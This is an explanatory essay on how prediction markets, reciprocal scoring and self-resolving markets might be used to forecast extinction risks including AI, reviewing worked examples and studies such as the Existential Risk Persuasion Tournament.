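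Suppose an event's true risk is 1 percent a year, and a trader who thinks it is 0.1 percent sells YES every year. He has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without a loss, and until he has one he will look like a better forecaster than someone who knows the true risk. If he made the same tenfold mistake about an event with a 20 percent annual risk, his chance of going 20 years without a loss would be only about 1 percent (own calculation).

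The post therefore proposes markets on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or the number of accidents with nuclear material or dangerous microbes. People survive these events, and the events recur, so optimists and pessimists both lose money when they are wrong. Fox also suggests bets on milestones, such as how much money AI safety research receives or when a head of state first discusses an intelligence explosion. He considers bets on trends like the price of computing power, but warns that a steady trend may have little to do with the extreme futures he wants to forecast.

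The price of a warning becomes a forecast of extinction only through two further numbers:

P(extinction) = P(warning) × P(extinction given the warning) + P(no warning) × P(extinction given no warning)

A market could offer a contract on whether an AI accident will kill at least 1,000 people by 2030. The table shows what the contract's price would imply about extinction by 2040 under three sets of assumptions, treating that price as a probability (own calculation).

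| Assumed chance of extinction after such an accident | Assumed chance without one | Forecast when the contract costs 10 cents | Forecast when it costs 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 3% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

The last row describes someone who thinks an accident would frighten governments into acting. When the contract's price doubles, her forecast falls slightly, while the forecast in the second row nearly doubles. All three people could agree that 20 cents is the right price. No market can supply the missing numbers either, because a contract on extinction after an accident has the same flaw as any other contract on extinction.

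Such a market is almost useless to someone who expects catastrophe to come without warning, because nearly all of the risk she sees is in cases where the contract resolves NO.

Contracts on small disasters also tempt people to cause the disaster for the payout, which extinction contracts don't. A commenter on Fox's post offered to bet that a large payout on a catastrophe would soon lead somebody to cause one. Another commenter answered that anyone can already buy oil futures and blow up a pipeline, yet terrorists don't seem to finance themselves that way. The danger is greatest for events one person could cause, such as a laboratory leak, and absent for meteors. Contracts on wars between nuclear powers would also face CFTC restrictions in the United States.

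### Betting on a protective law

Some people worried about AI want to bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on data centers or an agreement between the United States and China. Their motive, as described earlier, is that a YES buyer is more likely to be alive to spend her winnings if the policy is adopted.

Suppose a trader who fears extinction thinks a law has a 20 percent chance of passing. She puts her chance of surviving to spend her savings at 90 percent if it passes and 50 percent if it doesn't. If she would otherwise have kept the stake in savings, she should pay up to 31 cents for YES. Someone who doesn't fear extinction and also gives the law a 20 percent chance can expect to gain by selling it to her at 25 cents (own calculation). Unlike an extinction bet, this trade doesn't require a loan or trust between the two.

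An observer can't tell from her 31-cent limit how likely she thinks she is to survive. Her chances of surviving with and without the law affect the limit only through their ratio, so 9 and 5 percent would give the same price as 90 and 50. Working out even the ratio requires knowing that she gives the law a 20 percent chance. Her limit also falls to about 20 cents if the danger comes years after settlement and she would spend the winnings at once.

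Critics of the idea doubt that YES is the right side to buy, since a law that led to safe abundance would leave the buyer little use for her winnings. On the other side, an enthusiast who thinks fast progress will let people like him buy galaxies has a reason to buy NO, whatever he thinks of the law's chances.

These motives also make the price a less accurate forecast of whether the law will pass. If worried traders push the price to 25 cents when everyone believes the chance is 20 percent, newspapers will report the wrong odds. Detecting a five-point gap with reasonable confidence from how often such laws pass would take about 250 independent laws (own calculation), and ordinary mispricing on Kalshi and Polymarket is about as large as the gap.

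Critics also point out that if the law fails, a $100 bet on YES goes to whoever took the other side. The bet therefore gives them a reason to block the policy the bettor wants, and ties up money she could have given to the campaign for it.

### Settling on later forecasts

Fox mainly suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. He calls this "indirect and imperfect" but possibly the best method available for extreme futures.

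A contract of this kind might pay, on 1 January 2031, one cent for each percentage point in Metaculus's forecast that day of the chance of extinction by 2100. A trader who thinks the chance is 10 percent might see a two-thirds chance that the next few years go well and the forecast falls to 4 percent, and a one-third chance that they don't and it rises to 22 percent. The contract is then worth 10 cents to her on average (own calculation). This average has to match her own forecast if the later forecasters will know everything she knows and report honestly.

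A contract that settles on a later forecast can reward traders for predicting the forecasters' mistakes. Suppose a contract pays 1 cent for each percentage point in Metaculus's 2031 forecast of extinction. A trader who puts extinction at 10 percent, but thinks the forecast will still be 1 percent, should pay no more than 1 cent for it.

One person who replied to Fox reported a suggestion for choosing better judges, which is to name 20 fairly young people now whose judgment both sides respect and ask them in 2040. Their answers would still leave out the risk of extinction before 2040, because anyone who answers has survived until then. If there is a 5 percent chance of extinction before 2040 and a 10 percent chance afterwards for a world that gets that far, the total risk is 14.5 percent, but the judges will say 10 percent (own calculation).

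Manifold's *If humanity survives this century* is designed to remove this bias. In 2100, a panel of experts will estimate how likely humanity was, as of 2024, to survive until 2100. They will state the estimate as a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, alpha and beta. The average estimate is alpha divided by their sum. Each observed success adds one to alpha, and each observed failure adds one to beta. The experts will have observed one success, humanity's survival, so the market on alpha pays their median alpha minus one. If their alpha is 5 and their beta is 1, this correction lowers the average from 83 to 80 percent (own calculation).

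The correction works only if the experts have learned nothing except that humanity survived. Suppose that, given what is known today, the world is equally likely to be safe, with certain survival, or dangerous, with a 50 percent chance of survival. The overall chance of survival is then 75 percent. By 2100 the experts may have found out which kind of world they live in. If so, they will say 83 percent on average, because two-thirds of the surviving worlds are safe ones. They will also be so confident that subtracting one from a large alpha changes almost nothing (own calculation).

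The wait for payment is another difficulty, since at 4 percent interest a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 5 cents now. The Manifold market, described on its page as a proof of concept, has drawn only a little play money.

### Reciprocal scoring

The judges don't have to live in the future. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, settle forecasts within weeks by having forecasters predict each other:

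1. Recruit people with good forecasting records and split them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Ask every forecaster the same question, for instance how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
3. Pay each one more the closer her answer is to the *median* answer of the other group.

In their model, a forecaster cares a little about being right, wants the prize, and dislikes effort. Her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate of the truth and her estimate of what the others will say. If everyone's information is unbiased and she has no reason to think the others lean one way, those two estimates are equal, and she reports what she believes. A larger prize gives her more reason to gather information.

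The condition that forecasters expect no bias from the other group matters most for extinction. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10 percent, but expects the other group's median to be 1 percent, earns most by writing 1 percent. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody has reason to expect bias from a group with a strong record. They cite superforecasters, people whose short-term predictions have been unusually accurate, but no one has a record of forecasting extinctions.

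The paper discusses other ways the method could go wrong. A forecaster might ignore something she knows if she thinks the other group will miss it. But if that group has 50 people, each with an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. Two friends in different groups might agree on answers in advance, so organizers should keep membership secret. Forecasters might also be lazy. If Anna, Bob and Charlie earn a prize for matching, they can all write zero and collect it. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the tournament always does the work, and expect honest work to lead to one answer, their only way to match is to do the work too.

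Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices for the end of that month. One group competed for a prize based on actual outcomes, another competed for a prize based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random prize draw. The table shows the median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, with lower numbers being better.

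| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid on closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure and slightly worse on the second, and it beat the control group on both. But the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on actual outcomes, so the test shows that people will work to match a panel that is itself scored on outcomes. In a tournament on extinction, neither the panel nor the people trying to match it would be scored that way.

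Their second study had no such anchor. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths under 13 different policies, assuming that the government adopted each one immediately and changed nothing else. This wording avoids a problem with conditional contracts, which can make a law look harmful because governments pass it in bad times. The teams never spoke to each other, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

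They forecast the number of deaths much less accurately. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and had passed 316,000 for 2021 by late September. Two groups can agree closely and both be wrong if they overlook the same thing. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only about 15 percent.

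### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, extend the idea to a market in which people can see each other's forecasts. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and states a probability. After every forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders get a flat fee, and the market pays everybody else according to how far she moved the forecast toward the final one:

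payment = r × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the forecast before her trade, q is the forecast after it, r is the last forecast before the close, and ln is the natural logarithm. When she moves the forecast from 20 to 30 percent, she earns 0.08 points if the market closes at 40 percent and loses 0.08 points if it closes at 10 percent (own calculation). People can also trade shares under the same rules, with a YES share paying 40 cents if the last forecast is 40 percent.

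A trader should expect the final forecast to equal her own honest estimate on average, because the last trader has seen her forecast and everyone else's. But her forecast also influences the final one, and she earns more if the last trader confidently agrees with her, so she is tempted to exaggerate. The flat fee deals with this by ensuring that the market scores her only against someone at least k places later (k here is a number of traders, not the value of money). By then, other people's information has mostly outweighed her influence.

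The number of traders needed depends on how much each one knows. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for the largest possible gap between a trader's belief and the final forecast she expects. Under this formula, keeping the gap below one percentage point takes 45 later traders if each trader has one private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and 149 if the hints are right only 60 percent of the time (own calculation).

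Honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof requires traders to be perfectly rational, to care only about average winnings, to start from the same beliefs before they get their private hints, and to know all this about each other. It also requires the hints to be independent once the truth is fixed. This last condition is doubtful for extinction, because many people formed their views from the same few books and essays. There are also dishonest equilibria. For example, if every trader repeats the previous forecast, they all earn nothing, and none would gain by doing otherwise.

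Manipulation is a worse problem in a self-resolving market than in an ordinary one. Suppose a campaign group keeps pushing up the published probability of extinction. In an election market, other traders can bet against such a group and collect when the votes are counted. In a self-resolving market, a trader who expects the group to keep pushing earns more by betting with it.

Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and call for tests. Earlier experiments on simpler designs are fairly encouraging. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that ordinary and self-resolving markets on the same questions had practically the same accuracy. A laboratory study, *Self-resolving information markets* (2018), found that people could trade in much the same way in both. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people estimated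 the share of black balls. The two kinds of market were again equally accurate, but the review suggests that participants may not have understood how their market differed from a normal one. It also describes a 2012 experiment in which three designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market. These settled at a random time, on a fixed date, or at the average price weighted by trading volume.

All of these experiments needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy, so they can't show how people behave when no answer will ever arrive.

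*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a newer design in which traders submit evidence as well as beliefs, and a language model judges the evidence to settle the market. The paper proposes using it to test language models, where anyone can produce a new example of a failure. The design might work better for a contract on whether AI systems have some dangerous ability than for one on extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

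The largest attempt to apply some of these methods to extinction ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions.

The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they tried giving bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. They also asked about 2024, 2030 and 2050 so that researchers can later check whether people who forecast well for near dates also do so for distant ones.

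| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remain) | 6% | 1% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. A commenter on the report notes that the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38 percent from AI, 0.074 percent from nuclear war and 0.01 percent from engineered diseases.

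Months of discussion, with money for persuading others, changed few minds. This matters for the methods above, because they expect capable people who share information to end up close together. A forecaster paid under reciprocal scoring to match the experts' median would have written 6 percent, and one paid to match the superforecasters' would have written 1 percent. The choice of reference group would have settled the question before anybody made a forecast. (The discussion may not have been a fair test of persuasion. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details.)

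People who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This could be because better forecasters are less worried, or because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In the second case, anyone with a view near the middle would have found others easier to predict, whether or not the middle view was right.

The makeup of the groups also affects the medians. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk seriously. Experts willing to spend months forecasting extinction risk probably aren't typical of their field.

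The wording of a question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of a percentage lowered estimates about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities, and said a study of very low probabilities was under way. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would lower an estimate of 1 percent to 0.001 percent (own calculation).

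One of the shorter-term questions could be checked early. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, but by the summer of 2023 a leak had put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. This is evidence that they underestimated how fast companies would spend, but it is little evidence of whether the spending is dangerous.

In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) again report that specialists were more pessimistic and that neither side materially changed the other's views. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still favor reciprocal scoring for such questions, arguing that it would be worth the effort even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.
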